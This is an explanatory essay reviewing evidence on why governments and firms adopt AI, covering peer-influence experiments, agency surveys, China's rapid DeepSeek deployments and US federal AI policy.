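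Peers had no detectable influence in an experiment with Flemish politicians. For *Institutional isomorphism, negativity bias and performance information use by politicians*, George, Baekgaard and colleagues (2018) surveyed the city councillors of Flanders, and 1,240 replied. Each councillor read a real figure showing whether their municipality's ordinary income covered its running costs and loan payments. Some also read how the figure compared with the Flemish government's required minimum, the average of the neighbouring municipalities, or the level advised by the association of Flemish municipalities. All the councillors then rated how likely they were to use the figure in their work, and could leave an email address to learn more.

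The comparison with neighbours had no significant effect on any of these answers, although it changed councillors' view of how their municipality was doing, so they had clearly taken it in. The government's minimum, which municipalities face penalties for missing, raised councillors' intention to use the figure when analysing municipal finances by about 0.4 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The association's advice may have made councillors slightly more likely to leave an address, but the evidence is weak.

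Deciding whether to look at a financial indicator is very different from buying software. George and colleagues also point out that councillors in a large municipality may not see its small neighbours as a relevant comparison. The result still matters for Tarrow, because Belling is a neighbouring city. Bellé and colleagues told participants that all of the country's most reputable districts had made the same choice, which is a much stronger signal than one mayor's photograph in the regional paper.

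### Firms that learned what their competitors were doing

The best experiments on AI itself involve companies. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) used a Bank of Italy survey to ask roughly 3,000 firms what share of similar companies already used robots or AI. They then told a random half the actual share, calculated from the previous year's answers by firms of the same sector and size. Most firms had guessed too low, by about 25 percentage points on average. Finally, all the firms reported which technologies they intended to use by 2027.

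Of the firms that received the figure, 44.3% planned to use robots, compared with 37.6% of those that didn't. The estimated effects on plans to use AI were small, at 2.1 percentage points for predictive AI, which makes forecasts from data, and −0.2 points for generative AI, which produces things like text and images. These estimates are imprecise, and increases of 7 and 5 points, respectively, remain plausible.

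Cullen and colleagues suggest that firms were more cautious about following other firms on AI because it was newer and most users were still experimenting. About half of the uninformed firms already planned to use AI, which also left less room for an increase. The message may have contributed too, since it gave a single figure for robots and AI together, so no firm learned how many of its competitors used AI in particular.

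The robot result also needs some caution. Its p-value of 0.029 would no longer meet the usual 0.05 threshold after a correction for testing three technologies. The researchers didn't commit to an analysis beforehand. According to the trial's registry entry, *An Experiment on AI Adoption* (Cullen, 2025), they had already collected and analysed the initial survey when they registered the trial. However, the estimated effect was larger among firms that had underestimated their competitors most, as expected if the information caused it, although the difference between the two groups could be chance.

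A later, larger study did find an effect on AI plans. In *Innovation without borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in late 2025 with about 3,300 firms in twelve European Union countries. The researchers told a random half of the firms what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. The informed firms planned to put 10.13% of their investment over the next year into AI, against 8.33% for the other firms. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It mostly concerns how much firms would spend, as the effect on whether they would spend anything was too imprecise to establish.

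Every informed firm heard both figures, so the researchers used the firms' initial mistakes to separate the effect of domestic competitors from that of foreign ones. Suppose two firms guessed the foreign share equally well, but one guessed far too low for its own country. The message should raise that firm's estimate of its domestic competitors more and, if domestic competitors matter, also raise its own plans more. The researchers compared such firms with uninformed firms that had made the same mistakes. They estimate that when a firm expected one more percentage point of its domestic competitors to invest in AI, it raised its own planned AI share by 0.57 points. The estimate for foreign competitors was −0.22 and not significantly different from zero.

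Fear of losing customers would explain this pattern, since domestic firms are often the closest rivals. Learning would also explain it, since a Portuguese builder can probably infer more about the usefulness of AI from other Portuguese builders than from German ones. To separate the two explanations, Baumann and colleagues compared markets where many firms competed with markets where a few dominated. The domestic effect was larger in the competitive markets (0.80 against 0.42), which fits rivalry, but they warn that the estimate for those markets may be unreliable. In the Italian experiment, the effect on robot plans was if anything larger in markets that a few firms dominated. The two results conflict, and neither is precise enough to show which explanation is right.

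An experiment in Germany gives a reason to doubt that fear was the main motive. Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, gave firms information about productivity gains from AI and about how many firms in their industry used it. Firms that had not yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their own business after learning about their competitors' AI use. That reaction makes more sense if they took it as good news about the technology than if they were afraid of being left behind.

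Menkhoff also checked what firms did a year later and found that the information had made adoption more likely where the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. Some of that information was about productivity, so this result doesn't isolate the influence of competitors, but it does show that a few facts in a survey can affect what a company does.

The Italian and EU experiments measured only plans. UCLA Anderson Review's *Who Cares When Foreigners Adopt AI?*, a summary for general readers, reports that factories "initiated their own robotics installations" after learning that they were behind, but the Italian firms had only stated what they intended to do by 2027. Executives who have just heard that competitors are ahead may also give the answer they think is expected. The Italian team planned to survey the firms again after twelve months, which would help with both problems.

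It is unclear how much of this applies to public agencies. If firms responded because rivals could take their customers, the result is little evidence of how a permit office would behave, since no rival can take its customers. If firms responded because they learned about the technology from competitors' choices, officials could well do the same, but then the experiments are evidence of learning, not fear.

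### Fear, and the option of waiting

None of these experiments measured fear of falling behind. Bellé and colleagues told people what reputable districts would do, but never suggested that anyone would think less of a district that chose differently. *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz and Thommes, 2025) came closer, with an online experiment in which participants imagined choosing between AI and human expertise. Choosing AI led to more regret on average, but the difference was smaller when AI was the norm. Whether peers or supervisors set the norm made no significant difference to regret. The result fits the idea that people feel safer using AI once others do. It is weaker support for the critics' claim that officials dread being without AI, and the participants weren't described as officials.

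Participants in Bellé and colleagues' experiment also had to buy a system. They couldn't keep the old one, run a pilot or wait a year to see how the reputable districts got on. The experiment therefore shows that peers can influence which product officials pick, but it doesn't test the critics' claim, which is about whether agencies buy at all and how soon.

Participants also spent no public money and faced no angry councillors. This could have exaggerated the influence of peers, because people may follow others more readily when a bad choice has no consequences for them, or understated it, because nobody would blame these participants for choosing differently from their peers.

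Later experiments have studied officials' views on AI, but not whether they copy others' choices. *AI adoption in public administration* tested how willing public managers were to implement AI for various internal management purposes, and how willing other staff were to accept it. It found that scepticism prevailed. This makes it less likely that enthusiasm drives officials to adopt AI, though a sceptical manager could still buy it because a superior is worried about looking outdated.

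Like news about peers, warnings that AI could replace workers change managers' stated plans. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain watched a video about AI's productivity benefits, a video about its potential to replace workers, or an unrelated one. The video about replacing workers reduced their intention to adopt and promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a large effect for a short video. A council that hears about Belling's chatbot and about likely job losses in the same week might not change its plans at all.

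There seems to be no published experiment that tells officials how many comparable agencies use an AI tool and then checks what they buy. An association of municipalities could run one by sending several hundred towns the same independent test results for a chatbot and telling a random half how many similar towns already use it. It could also tell some towns, again chosen at random, that it will publish a list of adopters. A year later, researchers would count the pilots, contracts and refusals. If the number of adopters influenced only the towns told about the list, officials would probably have been protecting their reputations rather than learning from their neighbours.

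## Which agencies adopt AI, and what predicts it

Without such an experiment, researchers have to rely on what agencies have done and what their staff say about it. The two studies most relevant to the critics' claim seem to disagree. In China, pressure predicted which local governments adopted chatbots. In Canada, public servants expected more from AI when residents demanded better service, but pressure from peers made no clear difference.

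### Adoption in China, beliefs in Canada

Wang, Zhang and Zhao (2020) studied chatbots in Chinese local governments with event history analysis, which models how long something takes to happen. For each period, the researcher looks at governments that don't yet have a chatbot and compares those that launch one with those that don't. The hazard is the chance that a government without a chatbot launches one in that period. Suppose that, among cities without a chatbot, 8% of those under strong pressure launch one in a year and 4% of the others do. Strong pressure is then associated with twice the hazard. The analysis includes governments that never adopt, and it can account for changes over time, such as a new directive or a neighbour's launch.

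Wang and colleagues found that pressure encouraged local governments to launch chatbots, but that the governments' readiness determined how well the chatbots performed. A review of research on city chatbots, *Understanding chatbot adoption in local government*, also lists institutional readiness as a major factor in whether adoption succeeds. So pressure could well lead governments to adopt chatbots before they are ready, though the governments under the most pressure may also have been the best prepared.

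"Pressure" is also broad enough to include an order from a provincial government, many complaints from the public and a neighbour's launch, but only the last has much to do with fear of falling behind. Madan and Ashok cite the Chinese study as evidence that agencies imitate one another, but even imitation can have a defensive motive. *Bringing in horizontal strategic interactions* (Fan, Jing and Chen, 2025) links the bandwagon behaviour of Chinese local governments to avoiding blame, although the paper is about online public participation, not AI.

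The Canadian study measured opinions instead of launches. Madan and Ashok surveyed 272 people in federal, provincial and municipal government between April and June 2022. Respondents rated how far various pressures drove their organisation to adopt new technologies, and how much they thought AI would help it make better decisions, work faster and reduce clerical errors, among other benefits. The table shows the standardised coefficients. A value of 0.2 means that when one measure is a standard deviation higher, the other tends to be a fifth of a standard deviation higher. Asterisks again mark statistical significance.

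| What the survey asked about | Link with perceived benefits of AI | Link with consultants' influence |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' demands and expectations | 0.208* | 0.129* |
| Political changes, mandates and oversight bodies | 0.017 | 0.320* |
| Competition with peer agencies, economic change and demographic change | 0.066 | 0.323* |
| Contact with other agencies, outside groups and vendors | 0.060 | 0.290* |

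Madan and Ashok conclude that demand was the main driver at this early stage. That is a fair reading of the first column, but the survey is weaker evidence against imitation than it appears. Only one of the three questions in their measure of mimetic pressure (the third row) mentions other agencies. The other two are about changes in the economy and the population, which could make a city want new technology even if it were the only city in the country.

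The estimates are also too imprecise to rank the pressures with confidence. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for mimetic pressure from about −0.09 to 0.22, which includes the estimate for residents' demands. The two were even closer before adjustment for other pressures, when the correlation with perceived benefits was 0.20 for mimetic pressure and 0.27 for residents' demands.

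A bigger difficulty is that an agency can buy a tool without believing in it. A mayor may want a chatbot because Belling has one, without thinking it will reduce clerical errors. If fear leads agencies to buy tools that their staff don't expect much from, a survey of expected benefits won't detect that effect. The Chinese and Canadian results could therefore both be true of the same city, if pressure leads it to launch a chatbot that its staff don't expect to help much.

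Madan and Ashok interviewed 38 people, most of whom recognised some pressure to imitate others. Some described chief information officers competing to adopt the latest technology. One said that senior decision-makers read about AI in Forbes and decide that they have to have it too. But the interviewees agreed that the effect was weak, mainly because no peer agency had yet shown much value from AI. Another said that politicians were wary of AI because it was "fraught with political risk". The interviews aren't an independent check on the survey, because the researchers asked people to help explain its results, and 39% of the interviewees had also taken it.

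### The consultant finding

In the Canadian survey, consultants' influence was associated with every kind of pressure but had no significant direct link with perceived benefits (0.042). Madan and Ashok interpret this to mean that consultants create these pressures but affect officials' opinions of AI only when they can tie it to a particular service need. Interviewees described consultants and technology companies pitching directly to political leaders and circulating case studies of other cities' savings. If so, some agencies that appear to be copying each other are actually responding to the same pitch from a third party.

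The survey can't show that the influence runs in this direction, because an agency that already feels pressure from ministers and peers may hire consultants in response. The wording of the questions may also explain part of the pattern. The consultant question was whether external consultants and advisers "drive the adoption of new technologies", and the questions about residents, politicians and competitors used nearly the same phrase, so respondents inclined to agree with such statements would give higher answers to all of them. The measure of professional contact also includes whether staff approach consultants, so it partly overlaps with its supposed cause.

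Still, the link with residents' demands is the weakest of the four, as one would expect if consultants can stir up politicians more easily than they can stir up residents.

### What adopters say about need

In mid-2022, Chen, Gascó-Hernandez and Esteve interviewed staff at 22 US state agencies that used chatbots, nine of which handled unemployment insurance, for *The Adoption and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Public Organizations* (2023). Many of the decisions to adopt chatbots dated from the pandemic. Weekly calls to one unemployment office rose from 12,000–15,000 to more than 200,000 at the peak, a documented problem far more serious than Tarrow's eleven-minute queue.

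A surge in demand came up in 11 of the 22 interviews, agencies sharing experiences within the same state in seven, sharing between states in six, and vendors suggesting a chatbot in six. One client service manager recalled that when staff discussed the growing number of calls with the call-centre contractor, the contractor asked whether the agency had thought about a chatbot. The staff replied, "What is that?", so it is very unlikely that they had been anxious about not having one.

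Chen and colleagues nevertheless attribute adoption mainly to mimetic and normative pressures. Some of the behaviour they base this on looks more like learning. Agencies tried out other states' chatbots to see what they could and couldn't do, and the national association of workforce agencies held weekly meetings where members compared ways of coping. Their framework listed media attention and competition with other organisations as possible triggers for innovation, but neither appears in their table of what drove these agencies to adopt. Interviewees may have preferred not to mention such motives, particularly in front of colleagues in group interviews.

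The American and Canadian accounts are more alike than their conclusions suggest. In both, a service problem prompts agencies to look for a solution, and other organisations give them the idea. Madan and Ashok make this explicit in their model, where peers and consultants first shape officials' general picture of AI, and unmet demand then leads officials to look for something to use. The queue could explain why Tarrow would buy something, and Belling could explain why it would choose a chatbot. The purchase would then respond to a real need, though one that has not yet been demonstrated.

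The American study can't show how often this happens, because it includes no agencies without chatbots. The pandemic hit unemployment offices across the country. If the offices that didn't buy a chatbot had equally jammed phone lines and went to the same weekly meetings, neither the phone lines nor the meetings explain who adopted. The sample probably also overrepresents successful chatbots. The researchers found 47 agencies through Google searches and interviewed the 22 that were willing to talk, so they were unlikely to include an agency that had quietly removed its chatbot.

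*Artificial intelligence adoption in public organisations*, by Paglieri, Scalabrini and colleagues, emphasises need just as much. It is a case study of Italy's national welfare agency, based on documents and interviews with ten senior executives. It identifies an ageing population, constitutional duties and tight budgets as the main drivers, and describes adoption under these conditions as hardly a free choice. These pressures explain why the agency needs to process more cases with fewer people, but they explain much less well why it chose AI or why it did so when it did, since Italy has been ageing for decades. The case is also unlikely to show copying, because the agency has no domestic equivalent to copy.

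*The moderating role of government support in chatbot adoption intentions*, a survey of 341 senior managers in Malaysian federal agencies, also found that managers were more inclined to use chatbots when citizens demanded them and when their agency had the technology and organisation in place. But the survey measured intentions, which often don't lead to adoption.

### Money, cities and IT staff

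In Germany, better-equipped municipalities seem to be ahead in adopting AI, which suggests that need alone does not explain adoption. Clim, Man and Oncioiu (2025), in *Mapping Territorial Disparities in Artificial Intelligence Adoption Across Local Public Administrations*, assembled data for 2022 on 347 municipalities, 36% of which used at least one AI application. Adoption was more likely where incomes were higher, more people had degrees, more of the population was urban and a larger share of the administration worked in IT. Population size made no significant difference.

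The paper emphasises IT staff because each additional percentage point of IT staff raised the estimated chance of adoption by 5.6 percentage points, more than a unit of any other variable. But one percentage point is a large difference in IT staff, who made up only 3.1% of employees on average, while urbanisation ranged from 27% to 100%. Multiplying each variable's effect by its standard deviation gives a fairer comparison, and makes IT staff the weakest of four predictors. A typical difference between municipalities then corresponds to about 31 percentage points in the chance of adoption for urbanisation, 22 for education, 13 for income and 8 for IT staff.

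These figures deserve little weight. The paper also builds an index of AI adoption, but more than half of the index's weight goes to fully digital services and IT spending per resident, neither of which has to involve AI. The paper estimates a 72.4% chance of adoption for an "innovative" western municipality with at least 10% IT staff, although no municipality in the sample had more than 7%. Clim and colleagues acknowledge that the regional digital scores in their model come from an index designed mainly for comparing countries.

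If the broad pattern is right anyway, and rich, urban, well-staffed municipalities adopt AI first, that would slightly ease the concern that adoption is premature, since these places are better able to supervise what they buy. We could infer almost nothing about their motives from it, because the study has no measure of imitation. Cities have more callers than villages, but they also have more journalists, conferences and visits from vendors, so the urban effect could reflect need, capacity, pressure or a combination.

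In the German data, cities with more capacity were more likely to have AI, while in the Chinese study capacity mattered for performance after the launch. Perhaps a Chinese city that lacks capacity will launch anyway when the pressure is strong enough, while a German one can more easily do nothing. Or the two groups of researchers may have measured different things.

### Staff who start without their agency

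These studies all treat adoption as an organisation's decision, but one large survey suggests that much of the use of generative AI in government began without one. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries. In the seven European Union countries, 65% had used generative AI at work, but only 19% said that their organisation had adopted AI. The figures were 70% and 32% in the United States, 55% and 36% in Britain, and 84% and just over half in South Africa. In the team's 2023 survey of British public sector workers, only 22% had used generative AI.

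Leaders' anxiety can't explain most of this adoption. Staff began using tools such as ChatGPT for tasks like drafting emails without a mayor signing a contract or a councillor asking them to. Unlike the council in Tarrow, they could easily get direct evidence of whether the tool suited their own work. They could try it on a report that afternoon and stop if it didn't help. Of the 74% who had tried AI of any kind at work, roughly one in seven no longer used it. Around 80% of generative AI users said it made them more productive, though this is their own impression, not a measurement.

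Workers can fear falling behind too. Someone hoping for promotion may use AI because a colleague does. The survey has only indirect evidence of this. About 30% of users said that generative AI had increased what their employer expected of them. More than half said so in South Africa, compared with fewer than a fifth in each of the other regions. Rising expectations could push people to keep using it, but they don't explain why anyone started.

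Unofficial use by staff can also explain why managers buy AI. If half the staff are already pasting residents' letters into a consumer product, a manager has a good reason to buy an approved version with proper data protection. The purchase would be an attempt to regain control, but from outside it would look the same as one made to impress people, and the agency might well promote either as innovation. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know how many staff were using AI before the contract, which few agencies record.

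This argument is limited because people mostly use these tools for emails, documents and reports. Working directly with the public was the least common use in every profession. A clerk can open ChatGPT in a browser, but someone in charge has to buy a system that scores benefit claims for fraud or matches faces from a police camera. The survey is therefore not evidence against the claim that anxious leaders drive the adoption of the systems that can do residents the most harm.

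The gap in AI use between staff and organisations may also be smaller than it appears. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and nearly two-thirds of the sample were under 40. Such people probably use AI more than their colleagues. Some may not know what their employer has bought, since a classroom teacher has little reason to follow the education ministry's contracts. The answers also date from March 2025, and more organisations will have adopted AI since.

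Age is a more serious problem for the older studies. The Chinese paper appeared in 2020, and the Canadian survey and American interviews both took place a few months before ChatGPT was released. Madan and Ashok themselves expect imitation to matter more once AI is widespread and its value is clear, the same sequence Tolbert and Zucker proposed for civil service reform. Nobody seems to have repeated the Canadian survey to test this.

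### When neighbours adopt together

Larger samples wouldn't settle the matter, because neighbouring agencies tend to share much more than awareness of each other's chatbots. Suppose one region offers its 50 cities a grant for chatbots, and each month 10% of those without one buy one. Another region of 50 cities has no grant, and only 1% of those without a chatbot buy one each month. No official in either region knows what other cities are doing. After six months, about 23 cities in the first region have a chatbot, compared with three in the second. In the seventh month, a city with many adopters nearby is ten times as likely to buy one as a city with hardly any. A researcher who didn't know about the grant would see a very strong neighbour effect, even though no city had copied another.

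Adding the grant to the data would solve that particular problem. But a salesperson who visits Belling in May and Tarrow in June would produce the same pattern, and so would a flood that jams the phones in both. China Brief's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* reports that at least 72 Chinese local governments had deployed the Chinese AI model DeepSeek by early 2025. Those deployments could reflect copying, orders or the arrival of a useful product. Event history analysis gets the order of events right, but it has the same problem because Belling can adopt before Tarrow without influencing it.

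The Canadian survey asked the same people about both the pressure and the benefits, so a respondent's general enthusiasm for technology could have raised both ratings.

A better study would follow several hundred towns, starting before any of them had AI and including those that never adopt it. Each month it would record their call volumes, waiting times, grants, orders from higher levels of government, vendor visits, and the dates of any announcement, pilot, purchase, deployment or rollback. It would also survey officials at the start about which towns they compare their own with, since these may not be the nearest.

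It would then need some towns to adopt for reasons unrelated to the others, which expiring contracts might provide. Suppose Belling signed a seven-year contract for its phone system in 2020, and adds a chatbot when it replaces the system in 2027. The 2020 contract set that date, which has nothing to do with how many people ring Tarrow. Researchers could compare towns whose chosen peers had such contracts happen to expire with similar towns whose peers didn't. If the first group adopted sooner, with the same queues, grants and orders, the peers' launches would be the likely reason.

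Vendors could still bias the comparison, because the company that has just sold Belling a chatbot may visit Tarrow next. The study therefore has to record vendor visits. It should also check whether a town is more likely to adopt in the year *before* its peers' contracts expire. The town can't be responding to launches that haven't happened yet, so an effect in that year would suggest that some other shared cause is leading the towns to adopt.

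Even then, the researchers would know only that towns respond to their peers. To find out whether officials were learning from peers or protecting their own image, the researchers could test whether towns reacted more to a peer's published error rates or to its press coverage. They could also use pilot dates to check whether towns cut pilots short after a peer's well-publicised launch, as Tarrow might have done.

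## Rivalry between governments and orders from above

Such a study would record the orders towns received from higher levels of government, but not the reasons for them. A national government worried about another country's lead in AI might tell its regions to adopt AI faster. Tarrow's region then sets a target it can check, such as two AI services in every city by December. The city manager copies the target into a work plan, and the head of customer service buys a chatbot in November. Fear of a foreign rival led to the purchase, though nobody in Tarrow may have thought about that country.

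The goal also changes as orders pass down through government. The national government wanted to lead in AI, but Tarrow only wanted to meet a deadline. Tarrow could do that with a chatbot that no resident uses, even though such a chatbot would not help the country lead.

Officials who fear falling behind rivals should behave differently from officials who are only obeying an order. Those obeying an order will tend to act near the deadline, do roughly what the order demands and stop if their superiors withdraw it. Those who fear rivals will respond to what the rivals do, whether or not they have orders. The two motives are hard to separate when superiors promote whoever carries out their wishes first, because officials then compete to obey. China's local governments seem to work partly this way.

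### DeepSeek in Chinese local government

In January 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as the leading American ones. It cost much less to train, and anyone could download it and run it on their own computers.

By 10 February, Longgang, a district of the southern city of Shenzhen, had installed R1 on its government network and opened it to every department, according to Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* (2025). The eastern city of Suzhou had announced a deployment the day before. Xinhua's *Chinese cities embrace DeepSeek-powered services to accelerate smart governance* (2025) reports that more than 20,000 civil servants use the Longgang system. On 16 February, Shenzhen became the first city in its province to launch DeepSeek services for all its agencies, according to EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1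 powers SZ's government services* (2025). By 17 February, at least eight cities had made similar announcements, according to Jiang, Li and Yuan's *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* (2025).

On 18 February, Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "AI employees", DeepSeek-based assistants for particular jobs such as drafting penalty notices or sorting residents' requests. Together they cover 240 administrative tasks. Beijing's municipal government followed on 4 March with an adviser for businesses that it presented as an "AI civil servant". China Brief's figure of 72 local governments comes from a Chinese think tank's count from early March.

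DeepSeek reached 72 provincial and city governments in less than two months, which is very fast by Chinese standards. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) traced 115,679 policies through 3.7 million government documents and found that those begun by the central government reached an average of about 16 prefectures, the level below provinces, within three years. But most policies involve far more than adding a model to an existing network, so the speed may mainly reflect how little the first step required. Longgang, for example, had already launched 34 government AI applications since 2024.

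A week after the launch, a Futian district spokeswoman said that producing a government circular took minutes instead of five days, that formatting was more than 95% accurate and that error rates were below 5% (Wang, 2025, *AI 'employees' help streamline city services*). The last two figures may well be the same result stated twice, and a week is too short to learn how often the faster circulars need correcting. Futian did take supervision seriously, at least on paper. Each AI "employee" has a human guardian, who is accountable if anything goes wrong, according to an official quoted in Sixth Tone's *As DeepSeek Expands, China's Cities Roll Out 'AI Public Servants'*.

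### Who gave the orders?

President Xi Jinping met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and other entrepreneurs on 17 February. The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025) describes the meeting as a signal of support for private business. The meeting came too late to explain the first deployments, but there had been earlier signals. In 2024, several central departments had suggested using AI in "smart cities", and Beijing was already promoting AI+, an initiative to spread AI through the economy. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls AI+ a rallying cry rather than a plan that assigns duties to ministries. In March, the central government's annual work report backed the wide application of large AI models. China Brief noted that the central government had still not announced whether it would adopt DeepSeek itself.

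There was apparently no national order to deploy DeepSeek in February, but orders came from within the cities. Zhengzhou's Communist Party chief told senior officials to "deeply study and master" models like DeepSeek and use them in decision-making, and officials in Laibin received a similar instruction. A clerk in Zhengzhou who opened DeepSeek the following week was probably following orders, whatever the party chief's motive.

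Local leaders have strong career reasons to act on hints from Beijing. Luo and colleagues compared prefecture leaders who were promoted with those who weren't, scoring each on how early they adopted policies and how widely those policies eventually spread. If 300 prefectures adopt a policy, the first gets 300 points for it, the second 150 and the tenth 30. Each leader's scores are averaged over many policies, separately for those that began locally and those that began in Beijing.

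Before 2013, leaders who scored one standard deviation higher for local policies were 8.2% more likely to be promoted, while scores for central policies did not predict promotion. After 2013, local innovation no longer predicted promotion, and leaders who scored one standard deviation higher for central policies were 7.8% more likely to be promoted. The change remained after accounting for local economic growth. These are correlations, and the data end in 2020, so they don't show that installing DeepSeek helped anyone's career.

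If the same incentives applied in 2025, an ambitious leader would have wanted to be early in adopting whatever Beijing was about to promote. DeepSeek was an obvious candidate, and a leader who waited for a formal order risked finishing behind everyone who had guessed correctly. Adopting it early would have reflected both fear of falling behind and obedience to an order that leaders expected but had not yet received.

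Rivalry for promotion can also discourage cities from copying each other. Luo and colleagues found that leaders competing for the same posts were slightly less likely to adopt each other's policies, apparently because they didn't want to improve a competitor's record. Beijing, for instance, rejected Shanghai's widely praised auctions of car licence plates. An increase of one standard deviation in competition lowered the chance of a policy spreading between two places by 1.2%. This reluctance hardly arose with DeepSeek, because no mayor had invented it. Cities could all install the same model and still advertise something of their own, like Futian's "employees" or what Nanchang called "DeepSeek+Government affairs".

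The Carnegie Endowment attributes the surge of projects partly to provincial authorities' wish to attract investment and show administrative competence. In March 2025, the city of Xiamen published 110 possible uses for AI that its departments had proposed, with a contact for each so that companies could offer to build them. Many of the uses may meet a real need, but according to the Xiamen City Data Administration's *List of Artificial Intelligence Application Scenario Opportunities*, the purpose of publishing them was to help the AI industry flourish and create new sources of growth.

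### A cheap and famous model

DeepSeek might have spread widely without any rivalry or orders. Running a downloaded model on a government network avoids the expense of training one, and Jiang and colleagues quote a Guangzhou official who said that this lowered the threshold for provinces, cities and counties. An economist told Sixth Tone that DeepSeek had brought costs to an "inflection point". In Maggetti and Gilardi's example, people open their umbrellas at the same time because it is raining, not because they are copying each other. Similarly, hundreds of governments that had wanted AI for years could have bought it in the same month without watching each other.

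Some early uses fit this account. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, planned to use DeepSeek first on its complaints hotline, which is probably where a city trying to shorten waiting times would start. Guangzhou reported that waiting times on its hotline fell by 43% after it added DeepSeek "and other new technologies", so DeepSeek's share of the improvement is unclear.

But cost alone doesn't explain why the wave began when it did. Longgang's 34 earlier applications already used Chinese models, and Alibaba and other companies were developing increasingly good open models during 2024. R1 was better than most of these, but it also received heavy press coverage, which matters much more to a city seeking attention than to one trying to shorten queues.

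Each cause most likely explains a different part of the adoption. R1's release explains why so many governments moved within a few weeks, since there was no national order or change in the promotion rules in that period. Ambition explains why leaders announced their deployments so quickly and were so keen to be first. Instructions from those leaders explain why staff attended training. One session in the port city of Dalian drew more than 1,300 officials and business representatives.

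Announcements don't show how much each cause contributed, particularly because cities that decided against DeepSeek made no news. Researchers could learn more by comparing cities whose leaders were near retirement with otherwise similar cities, including in their hotlines and budgets, whose leaders still hoped for promotion. If the second group deployed DeepSeek much sooner, the model's low price wouldn't be the whole explanation.

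### Later use and official warnings

Many Chinese public bodies got DeepSeek by buying an "all-in-one machine", a server with the model already installed. *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, summarises a Chinese report on the market for these machines. Only one of the leading vendors the reporter asked had made a repeat sale, of two machines to a research institute. After April 2025, enquiries fell from hundreds a day to little more than ten. Ding concludes that the early buyers, which were state-owned companies and local governments, mostly wanted to tick a box.

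That conclusion fits adoption for show, but sales are an imperfect measure of use. A city that runs DeepSeek on its existing cloud, as Shenzhen does, has no reason to buy a machine, and one that already owns a machine may not need a second. Most of the people complaining about demand were salespeople. Usage logs from the 72 governments would show whether officials actually use the systems.

The Chinese researchers Li, Ruan and Wu, in *DeepSeek在政务服务应用中的问题与对策* (roughly, "Problems with using DeepSeek in government services, and what to do about them"), describe an attitude of "you adopt it, so I adopt it too" among local governments that hadn't properly considered what they needed. They say some spent heavily on DeepSeek and computing equipment that they then hardly used. In one of their examples, an AI system for administrative approvals sped up parts of the work but raised the total cost,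 because the agency had to add staff to check its output. Their company sells a competing AI customer-service product for government, so they have a commercial reason to warn officials against simply installing DeepSeek.

The central government took a similar view eight months after the first deployments. On 10 October 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the state planning commission issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, telling government departments to avoid "blind pursuit of technological leadership", redundant construction and forced use. Under the guidelines, counties should in principle use the models of the government above them instead of building their own, and departments should test models before launch and treat them as assistants to staff.

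These instructions suggest that Beijing saw haste as a danger, though they don't show how common haste was. They also fit a longer campaign against waste. CAICT's *数字政府建设发展研究报告* (2025), a state think tank's report on digital government, cites several other official orders, including one against "face projects" (projects built for appearances).

However, the guidelines also list 13 kinds of use that departments may explore, from answering residents' questions to predicting market risks, and encourage experiments with AI agents. Local leaders who have learned to act early on whatever Beijing wants now have to be both early and prudent, but it is much easier to show a visitor that a system exists than that the city considered it carefully.

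### Speed and safeguards in the United States

Public documents show how national rivalry led to new duties for agencies in the United States. An executive order of January 2025 made it national policy to sustain and strengthen American dominance in AI. In April the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum directed agencies to take a forward-leaning approach to AI, appoint chief AI officers and keep publishing inventories of their AI uses. Large agencies also had to produce strategies for removing obstacles to adoption. Officials who write these strategies are following an order and may have no view of their own about competition with China.

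The memorandum sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as whether someone receives a benefit. Agencies must test these systems and assess their likely effects before deployment, then monitor them, train their operators and make sure a human can intervene. People harmed by a decision need a way to appeal, and agencies should seek the views of users and the public. Agencies had a year to document that they were following these practices. They must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply until they fix it.

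These rules are meant to guard against premature adoption, but they have exceptions. Small pilots can be exempt, and a chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The same officer is also supposed to promote AI within the agency, and one whose reputation depends on adoption may find it hard to stop a system that the agency's head has just announced.

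The White House made its fullest case for speed in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages, and that slow adoption in large organisations is holding back AI's benefits. Its chapter on government gives a more ordinary reason for adoption, that AI can speed up manual processes and make services more responsive. It recommends providing access to advanced language models to all federal employees whose work could benefit from them.

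The two arguments support different kinds of adoption. If AI makes a country stronger by making its government work better, installing a tool that doesn't help an agency adds nothing to that strength, so rivalry is a reason to find out quickly what works. But if the aim is to give domestic AI companies customers, as in Xiamen, buying even a mediocre tool helps because the company still gets paid. This second argument could justify buying before there is any evidence of need, but it should then be judged as industrial policy, against other ways of helping the same companies. Military systems differ from civilian ones such as pension processing because an enemy's adoption can create a need that didn't exist before.

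### America.gov

On 29 September 2026, President Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot for information about the federal government. The stated aim was to make information and services easier to reach, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), and the site invited people to start there for anything they needed from government. This aim has nothing to do with other countries. Some eligible Americans never claim their benefits, which suggests that the problem is real. Evidence is still needed that a chatbot helps those people more than shorter forms or better search would.

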